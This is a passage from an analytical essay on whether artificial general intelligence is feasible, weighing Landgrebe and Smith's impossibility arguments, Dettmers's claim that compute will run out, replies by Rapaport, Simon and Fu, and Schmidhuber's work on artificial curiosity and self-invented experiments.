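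Riechers and colleagues don't address real shift, when the world produces something that was not in the mixture. Landgrebe and Smith's best example of it is conversation, in which each remark changes the context for the next and the speakers' intentions shift as they go. They conclude that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". The huge number of possible conversations doesn't establish this, because there are also far more possible photographs than anyone could collect, and networks learned to label photographs. Whether training material is adequate depends on whether new conversations resemble old ones in ways a learner can use. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on sequences of words that are absent from their training material, but almost any prompt of a few paragraphs is such a sequence, and current models routinely answer such prompts.

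### Could a large enough network, or a simulated brain, do it?

Landgrebe and Smith discuss two theoretical objections. (They also attack the benchmark scores that AI companies cite, which is a separate matter.)

The first objection starts from the universal approximation theorems, which Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989. A neural network with one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if it has enough units. If intelligent behavior is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network can therefore reproduce it.

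Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem guarantees only that suitable connection strengths exist, not that training would find them. That is correct, so the theorem does not prove that AGI is achievable. They also say that real situations do not stay within a fixed range, and that the theorem applies only to a stable function, which a complex system may not have. This last reply is weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and Friday, but their answer may still depend in a stable way on the question and everything that has happened to them since. In that case the function still exists, but its input is very long and keeps growing, so it may be very hard to learn.

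The second objection comes from physics. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, though it has to be a quantum computer if the system is quantum. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer can simulate one.

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they do not claim that minds contain anything beyond physics. They answer that the principle is a conjecture and that, even if it is true, a simulation needs the equations for the particular brain and its exact starting state. Nobody can measure all that, because a brain has about 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. This is a good answer. They accept that a simulation may be possible in principle, but assert what they call the "in-practice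 unobtainability of relevant models".

How much this argument proves depends on whether a model of the mind needs to track every particle in the brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek: a balloonist doesn't need to know the position of each gas atom and would only be distracted by having them all. Nobody knows yet at what level the computation that matters in a brain happens, but if it is the level of cells or something coarser, an engineer can ignore most of the brain's 10²⁶ particles.

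Landgrebe and Smith also reply that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only "one trajectory of a non-ergodic system" and would not predict an open environment. This objection seems weak, because each person is also one trajectory. A simulated brain that could see, hear and talk would deal with an open environment about as well as the person it was copied from, and no one requires that person to predict the environment first.

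### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, mainly objects that the book shifts between two meanings of "cannot". The word may mean that mathematicians currently have no method for modeling complex systems, or that no such method could ever exist. The book claims the second but, he argues, supports only the first.

To show that no method could ever exist, they would need something like Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, but instead surveys of existing methods and a report that leading physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says this revolution would have to be greater than the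 invention of the calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport observes that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined the calculus either.

The objection succeeds against the claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, but it weakens the claim of practical impossibility less. If AGI did require a mathematical revolution of that size, a sensible person might well expect AGI never to be built, even without a proof. Rapaport himself says the book shows at most that the task is practically impossible with current mathematics.

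Rapaport's second, deeper objection is that AGI does not require the kind of model that Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can have. He compares them to someone who shows that no ladder can reach the moon but overlooks rockets. Landgrebe and Smith write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof. But people make inexact predictions all the time, and human drivers crash. Rapaport draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model leaves things out and that thinking would be impossible otherwise. An agent that tried to take account of everything would never act.

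Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever demanded a perfect model. They say that mathematics cannot model any complex system well enough, and that scientists cannot even explain how a foraging parrot masters a situation it has never met. This is consistent with their definition of adequacy, but their argument is then no longer mathematical. If "adequate" means good enough for the job, someone has to find out how good a model the job requires, and no theorem about complex systems can settle that. Rapaport notes that their book comes close to defining complex systems as those that no one can model predictively. If that is the definition, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that the brain is complex and can't simply observe that it is.

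Simon asks which aspects of a mind an engineer would have to copy. Nobody can predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit next week, but meteorologists can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, a machine that could not predict what a particular person will decide tomorrow might still be as intelligent as people generally are. It need not even be typical of people. Simon mentions the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that musicians used to make music even though it could not reproduce the tiny irregularities of a human drummer.

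### Does building a mind require a model of one?

Evolution produced human intelligence without a model of anything, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why people couldn't build an intelligent machine without a model of the mind. They argue that people design a machine to behave in a certain way, and that they can do this only with a mathematical model that predicts its behavior. Evolution happened inside a vast complex system that included the whole living world, and nobody can engineer a copy of it because nobody has a mathematical account of how it works. In effect, the only way they allow for people to make intelligence without mathematics is to have children.

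That is a poor description of how people build neural networks. Engineers write a rule for adjusting the connections, choose the data, and test the result. They do not need a model of the skill the network should learn. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin, whom Rapaport quotes, made a similar point in 1977: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Landgrebe himself compares the design method behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because the designers tried different data and network structures until something worked. He and Smith also admit that engineers make tires without a mathematical model of how friction slows a car, and rely on testing instead.

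Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on the claim that the finished program, however the engineers arrive at it, runs on a computer, and a computer is a logic system. They argue in their book that every computable model is therefore a model of a logic system, even when someone uses it to approximate a complex one. Simon thinks this confuses the system doing the modeling with the system being modeled. He points to Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, yet in general you have to run it to find out what it will do. He also argues that neural networks show several of the seven properties during training, when their parameters change constantly and small differences can lead to very different end states. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such systems merely imitate some of the output of complex systems. But AGI in this debate means a machine with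 intelligent output, so imitating the right output would be enough.

As with the Ingenia theorem, though, the success of evolution is only weak evidence that engineers can do the same in a reasonable time.

### Learners that never stop learning

The argument from distribution shift applies to a system that engineers train once and release with a fixed *f*. A system that continues to collect data after its release can update *f* as the world changes.

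In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) dropped the usual assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution and asked when a learner's long-run average error can shrink to zero, whatever fixed rule connects situations with correct answers. He showed that it can whenever the probabilities of the process generating the examples stay the same over time, whether or not the process is ergodic. It can also do so for many processes whose probabilities change.

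Hanneke's condition is roughly that, however all possible situations are sorted into a list of kinds, the share of the learner's future spent in kinds it has never met must shrink toward zero as it gains experience. New things may keep happening forever, provided they take up less and less of the time. Hanneke proved that no method that stops adjusting after training succeeds under every process that meets this condition, but one that keeps adjusting to the situations it encounters can, even if nobody tells it the correct answers after training. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, found a similarly general method for learners that are told the correct answer after each prediction.

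These theorems apply in the infinite long run and set no upper limit on the time or computing power the learner will need. They also assume that the correct answer to a given situation never changes. *Prospective Learning* (2024) relaxes this assumption for changes that follow a pattern. For example, if a shop's customers want different things in summer and winter, a learner that ignores the date will make errors. If it takes the date as an input, it can, under suitable conditions, come as close as you like to the best possible performance.

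Landgrebe and Smith can reply that human life never stops producing new kinds of situation and that its changes follow no pattern. They say they are confident that no learning system will stay reliable under sustained shift. It would be hard to prove them wrong by observation, and they can't prove themselves right that way either, because Hanneke showed that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process meets the condition for learning.

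A bigger problem for the skeptics is that their argument applies to brains as well as machines. Hanneke's definition of a learning method does not require that a computer be able to run it, so if the world is too irregular for every learning method in his sense, it is also too irregular for a brain that learns from experience. A brain might still do well because its inductive bias suits the world it lives in, but then a machine with a similar bias could do well too.

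The authors reply that brains do not work like this. They think a human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an animal acts intelligently when it suddenly does something appropriate in a new situation, without trial and error.

People certainly do this sometimes, but they may not do it unprepared, since every adult has had a childhood, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that intelligence took billions of years to evolve. Simon also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument implies. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella when the weather is unpredictable, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. If getting by like this counts as coping, a machine with imperfect models might cope too, and if it doesn't, people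 don't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith accept this dilemma but say they never made the argument it defeats. They maintain that human intelligence can be applied to any subject. They also maintain that only a complex system could have this ability, which is the claim they needed to establish.

A machine that chooses its own experiments has another advantage in that it can examine what has changed, while the learner in Hanneke's theorems has to take whatever data arrive. It also runs the risk illustrated by the gamble, because a robot that destroys itself in one experiment learns nothing from the next, however good the odds were on average. Machines can reduce this risk by practicing in simulation or by sharing what many copies have learned, much as players who pooled their winnings after each round would come closer to the 5% average.

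Under Scheler's definition, such a machine would get no credit for what it learned by experiment. Neither would a baby who drops a spoon twenty times to see what happens, though this is the kind of learning Schmidhuber wants machines to imitate.

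## The argument that computing resources will run out first

An engineer can grant that a machine could learn to be generally intelligent and still think nobody will ever have enough computing power to build one. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued this in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He specializes in making neural networks run on less hardware. He thinks people who expect AGI treat computation as abstract, when it is a physical process that takes up space and uses energy. He also thinks chips have nearly stopped improving.

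Dettmers thinks today's AI is useful. A month later he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that people who don't learn to use them will fall behind.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make the combining very efficient but help much less with the fetching, because memory takes up room, and the more of it a chip has, the farther away most of it must be. According to Dettmers, the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance.

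Dettmers's example is the cache, a store of data on the chip itself. Chips have several levels of cache built with the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the data have farther to travel. Designers now give so much of the chip to memory that the arithmetic units take up a trivial share. Dettmers writes that a chip capable of 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations a second) would be easy to make but useless, because memory couldn't supply data fast enough.

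Some published figures show the size of the problem. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the strengths of its connections), stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of them for every token, meaning every word or piece of a word that it produces. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and *We wouldn't build a GPU today* works out the limit for Nvidia's B200, which reads 8 terabytes a second from memory:

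8,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 57 tokens a second

SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists the same chip's arithmetic speed as 2,250 trillion operations a second. Each parameter needs about two operations per token, so the chip could process about 16,000 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

That is the worst case, in which the chip serves one user. If it serves many at once, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, and with about 280 users the arithmetic would take as long as the memory reads. In practice the chip must also move separate data for each conversation, so it never reaches that balance. Still, the bottleneck depends partly on how people use the chip, and Dettmers himself notes that the most efficient deployments need a large user base.

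### Exponential costs and the end of better chips

Dettmers's next premise is that "linear progress needs exponential resources". If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, the fifth step takes 10,000 times as much as the first. Language models behave roughly like this, since each tenfold increase in computing cuts their prediction error by a similar fraction.

He offers two reasons why this should hold generally. Machines take up space, so the more of them you pool, the more they get in each other's way. And most new ideas in a field refine old ones, so their benefits overlap. He compares AI with particle physics, where experiments costing billions have ruled out theories without repairing the standard one. His claim is a generalization from experience and, unlike the intractability theorem, has no proof. It also doesn't specify how steep the exponential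 is, which matters a great deal.

For years GPUs also improved exponentially, which offset the rising cost, so roughly steady spending bought steady progress. Dettmers thinks this has ended. He says GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018 and manufacturers have since added features that each give a one-time gain. Lower precision is the clearest example. A chip that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16 moves half as much data, and going down to 4 bits halves it again, but a number needs at least one bit, so there is little left to cut. He expected gains from arranging chips better in their racks to run out in 2026 or 2027, and he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

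Dettmers also defines AGI more broadly than most people do, because he includes physical work. He argues that robotics follows similar scaling laws and that data from the physical world cost too much to collect. He adds that many of the tasks robots still can't do, such as stitching sleeves to a T-shirt, aren't worth automating. That would explain why nobody builds robots for these tasks, but it doesn't show that building them is impossible.

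The point about data is more serious, especially for Schmidhuber. A robot that invents its own experiments still has to carry them out, and cheaper chips do not speed up physical events such as a spoon falling. Simulation helps only as far as the simulated world resembles the real one.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice president at Together AI, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that developers waste most of the computing power they already have.

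The usual measure is model FLOP utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a model uses. Fu puts it at about 20% for training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and often below 10% when a finished model answers users. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* also describes the gap between theoretical and achieved performance as large. Fu thinks engineers can close much of this gap by designing software and hardware together and by training with 4-bit numbers. He also calls models a "lagging indicator", because developers had trained the models of 2025 on older chips, and the results from clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs were not yet known.

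Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, and nobody reaches 100%. If each step in ability takes ten times the computing, that is less than one step. The memory bottleneck also causes some of the idle time, so low utilization partly supports Dettmers's argument. Larger clusters add capacity but cost more, and he says those rising costs cannot continue. Fu's figures are good evidence against the claim that scaling had a year or two left, but weak evidence against the claim that it must end.

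But Fu only needs scaling to last until AGI is built, and Dettmers gives no estimate of how much computing that would take. This seems to me the biggest weakness in the essay, because nobody can show that resources will run out *first* without some idea of how much AGI requires.

The two men discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where they agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Fu also said that AI agents had become good at writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how much of a chip's speed a model can use. If so, AI can help close the gap he describes.

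Forecasts of this kind have failed before. In 2008, Dave Turek of IBM warned that an exascale computer (10¹⁸ operations a second) could need 2 gigawatts if it used only ordinary processor cores. Duraisamy (2026), in *Ode to relentless engineering*, recalls using a picture of the Hoover Dam to make the same point, and notes that today's exascale machines need about 20 megawatts, a hundredth as much. Engineers avoided the condition in Turek's forecast largely by switching to GPUs.

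Dettmers could call that switch another one-time gain, but a long enough series of such gains looks just like steady progress. *We wouldn't build a GPU today* discusses possible next gains from chips that only run trained models and from more exotic chips that compute with light or heat. The exotic chips could bring larger gains, but using them would require rebuilding more of the surrounding software and equipment.

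### What the brain's power use shows

General intelligence does not inherently need much energy, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* estimates that "training" an extremely intelligent person takes no more than 3 megawatt-hours, which is what a brain uses in about 17 years. SemiAnalysis reported in October 2026 that companies had 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction, enough to power three billion brains.

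Dettmers argues from biology that human brains are as large as the food supply allows, since a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and that digital computing is close to a similar limit. The comparison doesn't work well, because data centers get their energy from a power grid rather than from food. AGI also only has to match human brains, so a limit on their size wouldn't prevent it.

The brain's efficiency is much weaker evidence about what silicon can do. A brain stores what it knows in the same connections that do the processing, so it avoids much of the data movement that slows chips down. It also packs those connections in three dimensions, while chips are mostly flat and would overheat if engineers stacked them as densely. And the figure of 3 megawatt-hours leaves out evolution, which produced the brain's basic wiring.

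### Schmidhuber's thirty years

Schmidhuber's confidence rests on his claim that the price of computing falls tenfold every five years. At that rate, a dollar buys about 58% more computing each year (10^(1/5) ≈ 1.58), and the amount doubles about every 18 months.

If the price of computing fell tenfold every five years, a computation that costs a billion dollars today would cost a thousand dollars in thirty years. If each step in ability takes ten times as much computing, a developer with a fixed budget could advance six steps in that time. The result depends heavily on how fast prices fall. If each tenfold fall took ten years, the same budget would buy a thousand times as much computing after thirty years, enough for three steps.

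The past fall in computing costs is close to Schmidhuber's figure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the cost of computing. If they are comparing exponential rates, computing got about 1.5 times cheaper each year (13^(1/6) ≈ 1.53), or between eight and nine times cheaper in five years. But Dettmers denies that the trend survived 2018, and a historical average can't settle that. If he is right, Schmidhuber can't count on the millionfold gain.

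### Better algorithms in place of better chips

The 13-fold fall in price matters more to the dispute than the trend in computing. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Chips cannot account for most of that drop, so the rest must come from better algorithms, smaller models and competition between sellers. This undermines the premise that AI will stop getting cheaper when chips do.

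The number is uncertain. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies briefly charge a premium for anything new. One reader of their article pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall. Estimates also vary by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

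More importantly, these prices are for abilities that some model already has. *The Price of Progress* also finds that the price of running the best models of the day has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Dettmers's premise about exponential costs therefore holds at the frontier, where anyone building AGI would have to work.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that models could be compared even if they had never been tested on the same benchmarks. It estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, developers can get the same results with a tenth of the computing power after about 15 months, without better chips or more money. This is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's view that ideas are running out as well. He may be right that the transformer, the network design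 behind most language models, is "close to physically optimal", but developers can still find better data and better ways of training it.

The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, who writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cluster of 100,000 B200 chips at Fu's 20% utilization could perform that many in about 26 days. Frontier models are therefore not yet close to the limits of existing hardware. However, Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, so if chips stopped improving, algorithms might improve more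 slowly too.

Even the memory bottleneck has eased somewhat. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, by a measure that counts memory and communication between chips, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the number of chips sold, but the difference between them suggests that manufacturers are easing the bottleneck Dettmers worries about. He expected some such gains until 2026 or 2027, so the figures don't yet contradict him.

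Dettmers's case is strongest on money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Three more years of that growth would take it to about $2.6 trillion a year. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before then, and progress would have to rely on algorithms and whatever improvement is left in the chips. That could delay AGI for a long time. To rule AGI out, Dettmers would need to show that the remaining gains add up to less than AGI requires.

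## Schmidhuber's laboratory and machines that invent their own experiments

Cheap computing helps only if there is a program worth running on it, and Schmidhuber thinks he has had the outline of one since 1990, when he was a doctoral student at the Technical University of Munich. His model is babies, who soon get bored with both what they understand and what makes no sense to them. What they learn in play helps them later, when they have a goal. Schmidhuber calls the machine version of this play *artificial curiosity*. He and his colleagues have kept building new variants of it since then, mostly at the IDSIA institute in Lugano.

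### A reward for surprise

The 1990 design has two neural networks. The controller chooses actions, and the world model predicts what the machine will sense next. Training reduces the model's errors. Unusually, the controller's reward grows with those errors, so it learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from those situations, its errors and the controller's reward shrink, and the controller moves on to something else. Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, describe this as a game in which each sequence of actions amounts to the question "What happens if I do that?" and the model has to answer it.

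The controller can use the same reinforcement learning for curiosity as for an ordinary goal, such as finding a charging station, and it can add the two rewards. Curiosity should not distract it from the charging station forever because, as Herrmann and colleagues point out, the reward for an answer disappears once the model has learned it, whereas a reward for eating comes back several times a day.

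That works only if the model can learn the answer. Suppose the machine finds a television showing static. The model can never predict the next picture, so its error stays high, and the controller collects its reward for as long as it keeps watching. Schmidhuber pointed out this flaw in his own design in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). The same thing can happen with non-random events that are too complicated for the model.

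### Rewarding improvement instead

Schmidhuber's repair was to reward *learning progress*, the drop in the model's error, in place of the error itself. Suppose a robot can watch static, practice rolling a ball, or flip a light switch that it already understands. It tries each activity for one round, with these results:

| Activity | Error before | Error after | What the 1990 rule pays next | What the 1991 rule pays |
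|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rolling the ball | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Flipping the switch | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Under the 1990 rule, static and the ball give the same reward at first. After one round static gives a higher reward, so the robot stays in front of the television. Under the 1991 rule, the robot picks the ball. If further practice lowers the error to 0.2 and then to 0.15, the reward falls to 0.1 and then to 0.05, and the robot eventually turns to anything else it can still get better at predicting.

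The error on static rises and falls by chance, so a rule that rewarded every drop but didn't penalize rises would make static rewarding again. The 1991 system adds up positive and negative changes, so the fluctuations on static cancel out over time.

The controller also needs a way to predict where progress is likely. The 1991 system had a third network that estimated how reliable the model's predictions were in each situation, and the change in this estimate served as the reward. A fourth network estimated how much reward each action would bring in the long run. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) gives an example of how a machine can anticipate progress in places it has never visited. If every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise, the controller only has to learn to open the next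 red box.

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the 1991 experiments in an artificial two-dimensional world with 100 states, which responded partly at random and partly predictably. When curiosity guided exploration, the model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The gain was large, but random exploration is a weak baseline and the world was very small. Schmidhuber expected the advantage to grow in more complex worlds.

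### Information, bets and compression

In 1995 Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber replaced the drop in error with *information gain*, which measures how much an observation changes the model's probabilities. To calculate it, add up the following over all possible outcomes:

new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability)

Suppose the model gives a drawer a 50% chance of opening. The robot pulls, the drawer opens, and the model raises the chance to 75%. The gain is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. Suppose instead that the drawer has opened half the time over hundreds of pulls. One more pull barely changes the model's estimate, so the gain is close to zero, even though the result is as uncertain as it was on the first pull.

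This version's weakness is that it recognizes only statistical patterns. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of pi. They look random to a learner that predicts each digit from the last few, so it would find nothing to learn and move on, although a very short program computes all of them.

The first machine also had to predict everything it would sense, down to the last pixel. Between 1997 and 2002 Schmidhuber built a system that could choose what to predict. Two modules, the "left brain" and the "right brain", write small programs and bet on the results. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, they bet on whether storage cell 15 will contain the number 5 when a program stops. If the modules disagree, the system runs the program, and the winner takes a point from the loser. They earn nothing when they agree, and neither can expect to gain by betting on a coin toss. Each module does best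 with questions that it has learned to answer and its opponent has not.

Schmidhuber reports that in several experiments the curious machines also collected ordinary rewards faster. He adds that one can always design a world in which curiosity makes a machine do worse.

His 2010 survey brings all these machines under one formal theory. The ideal machine has a model of everything it has sensed and done, a method for improving the model, a reward for each improvement, and a reinforcement learner that seeks more of that reward. The theory measures improvement by compression. Let *h* be the machine's whole history, and let *C*(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits it takes to write down the model *p* plus whatever *p* fails to predict about *h*. When learning changes the model from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the reward is

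*C*(*p*₁, *h*) − *C*(*p*₂, *h*)

Suppose a camera has recorded 1,000 positions of falling balls, and the old model lists them at 10 bits each, for a total of 10,000 bits. A new model contains a law of falling that takes 200 bits to write down, and each position then needs a correction of only 2 bits. The new total is 2,200 bits, so the reward is the 7,800 bits saved. The model's own bits have to count, because otherwise a model that memorized the recording would look perfect. Both models must also be measured on the same history, or a machine could earn a reward just by moving on to easier data.

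Schmidhuber thinks this principle explains much of human culture, and the full title of *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) mentions art, science, music and jokes. Physics fits well, because a law of gravity shortens the description of many falling objects. The claim is much harder to test for music and jokes, because nobody can measure how many bits a listener's brain needs to encode them.

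The theory also describes a mathematically optimal curious machine, but no computer could run it in finite time. Some related machines are computable and optimal in the very long run, but may be enormously slow before then. The theory does not determine what a machine with a fixed number of operations per second should do, and this is the kind of machine that skeptics have in mind when they deny that AGI is feasible. Schmidhuber writes that in practice "one has to resort to approximations and heuristics".

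### PowerPlay

A neural network that learns something new often loses an older skill. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a system that cannot, because it keeps a list of every task it has learned and accepts no change that would spoil one of them. It starts with some simple problem solver and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a new task together with a change to the solver.
2. Check that the present solver fails at the new task.
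3. Check that the changed solver succeeds at the new task and at every task on the list.
4. If both checks come out right, add the task to the list and keep the changed solver. If not, propose another pair.

Having to find a task as well as a solution makes each step easier, because the system can choose a problem just beyond its present abilities. The new task may also be to do an old one faster or with a simpler solver.

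The search tries short proposals first. In the version the laboratory tested, a proposal of ℓ bits gets up to 2^(*m*−ℓ) computing steps in round *m*. In round 10, the limit is 128 steps for a proposal of 3 bits and one step for a proposal of 10 bits. These limits double in the next round. The system keeps the first pair that passes, so it favors tasks that are quick to describe, solve and check.

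Checking old tasks could become very slow as the list grows. PowerPlay can avoid much of this work by recording which parts of the solver each task uses and retesting only the tasks that depend on a changed part. If the world can change, a failed retest might mean either that the solver has lost its skill or that the world is now different. The strict version therefore checks only that the solver still responds to the recorded inputs with the recorded actions. This guarantees that the solver keeps its old behavior, though that behavior may no longer solve the task.

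Schmidhuber lists greediness as PowerPlay's first drawback. It always takes the easiest new task, so a long run of easy ones can keep it from learning something hard and valuable. But he expected a solver of limited size to run out of easy tasks soon.

*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested the method on two problems. In the first, a small neural network gave every point in a square one of two labels. To invent a task, the system picked a point, looked up the network's current label for it, and required the opposite one. Because the method favors simplicity, the boundary between the two labels was straight at first, but it began to bend after a few tasks and became more crooked as the list grew. The system therefore invented harder tasks over time, but no label was right or wrong to begin with, so the network learned only to satisfy arbitrary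 demands.

The second experiment used a recurrent network, in which signals can loop back, giving it a memory. It had 80 main neurons and 1,120 connections, and it moved a window of 81 by 81 pixels over a single photograph of Lugano. The network received 25 brightness values from the window, with finer detail in the middle, as in a human eye. Each task was a set of input numbers for which the old network did not halt in the time allowed. The changed network had to halt, usually after moving the window about. The internal state in which it halted became the result it had to reproduce from then on.

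In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system found and solved 340 tasks of its own. Of these, 67 were new sequences of actions, none longer than 27 steps, and the other 273 simplified the solver. A typical task used about 600 connections, but learning a new one changed only 2.9 on average, although the search proposed changing between one and fifteen. New skills therefore reused most of the existing connections. The acceptance rule partly explains why the changes were so small, since changing fewer connections is less likely to spoil an old skill and is quicker to check.

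Neither experiment included a task from outside. Srivastava and colleagues left it to future work to test whether a system learns useful tasks faster after playing by itself for a while. This test matters most for the question of AGI, because 67 ways of looking at a photograph are of little use unless they help with other tasks.

### A curious humanoid robot

The laboratory also tested curiosity-driven learning on real robots. As *Learning tactile skills through curious exploration* (2012) explains, engineers often have to reprogram a robot after even a slight change in its task, and a robot that had already learned what it could do might spare them some of that work. The robot in that study, a finger with a touch sensor, learned movements that produced different kinds of contact and learned to tell these kinds apart.

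In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) wrote that most earlier results came from "toy scenarios" such as simulated mazes. A robot arm at the laboratory had built towers without any reward for stacking, but people had programmed its pick-and-place movements and designed the visual features it used. For a harder test, Frank and his colleagues chose the iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child.

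In their first experiment the learner controlled four joints of one arm. The researchers allowed each joint three positions, giving 3⁴ = 81 poses. From each pose the learner could try to move the arm to 16 neighboring poses, giving 1,296 possible moves. It had to find out where each move actually ended, and most ended as intended. A few would have strained the shoulder cables or driven the arm into the body, and in those cases the engineers' safety program pushed the arm away.

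The curious learner was rewarded for information gain. It tried all 1,296 moves in about half the time taken by one that always picked the least-tried move available in its current pose, and it explored more efficiently than a random learner. It returned most often to the moves that the cables disturbed.

In the second experiment, the iCub stood at a table while three separate learners controlled its two arms and its torso. None of the learners received the positions of the body parts the others controlled. After 18,000 moves, in a little over two days, the robot had taken to leaning forward and touching the table, although nobody had given it a reward for touching things.

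Frank and colleagues call this promising, and it is probably the laboratory's most lifelike result. But the robot touched the table so often partly because of how they had divided the problem. An arm can hit the table only when the torso leans forward, and the arm's learner had no information about whether it was leaning, so the result of lowering the arm seemed partly random. Information gain from random outcomes does shrink eventually, but slowly. In the paper's worked examples, a move that always succeeds yields 0.0052 on its third try after the initial setup, whereas a move that ends somewhere different each time still yields 0.0283. A learner with information about the whole body might have learned the table's effects sooner and touched it less.

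They divided the problem because treating all 12 joints together, with three positions each, would have given 531,441 poses with 4,096 neighbors each, or nearly 2.2 billion moves. The robot made about one move every ten seconds, so trying each move once would have taken about 690 years. A faster computer would hardly have helped, because the robot took roughly ten times as long to move as the computer took to update its plans. To learn about a whole body, a curious robot would have to generalize from a tiny fraction of the possible moves, but this one kept a separate record for each move.

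Frank and colleagues chose the poses by hand, which they consider the main shortcoming of their work. The robot decided which move to try next, but only from a list that people had written.

### Experiments written as neural networks

By 2022 the laboratory had a design in which the machine also invents the experiments it can run. In the system that Herrmann and colleagues propose, the controller outputs all the connection strengths for a new neural network, which serves as the experiment. This network may act on the world or only compute internally, and it finishes by outputting yes or no. Before it runs, the world model has to predict the answer from the connection strengths alone. A large enough recurrent network can run any program, so the controller could in principle pose "any scientific question with a computable solution".

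They tested two simplified parts of this design separately and left combining them to future work. In the first test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a two-dimensional plane while a fixed field of forces pushed it around. The agent lost 0.1 points per step and earned 100 for coming very close to the goal. Because this world contained no randomness, the researchers could safely return to the 1990 rule of rewarding the controller for the model's errors. Over 30 runs, the curious controller reached the goal more often per step than random experiments did. A controller without curiosity usually never reached it, because the reward for the goal was too rare to guide its training.

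The simulation's physics were also fully differentiable, so the training algorithm could calculate exactly how a small change in an experiment would change the result. The controller would not have this advantage in the real world. The researchers say standard reinforcement learning could be used where such calculations are impossible, but they did not test this here.

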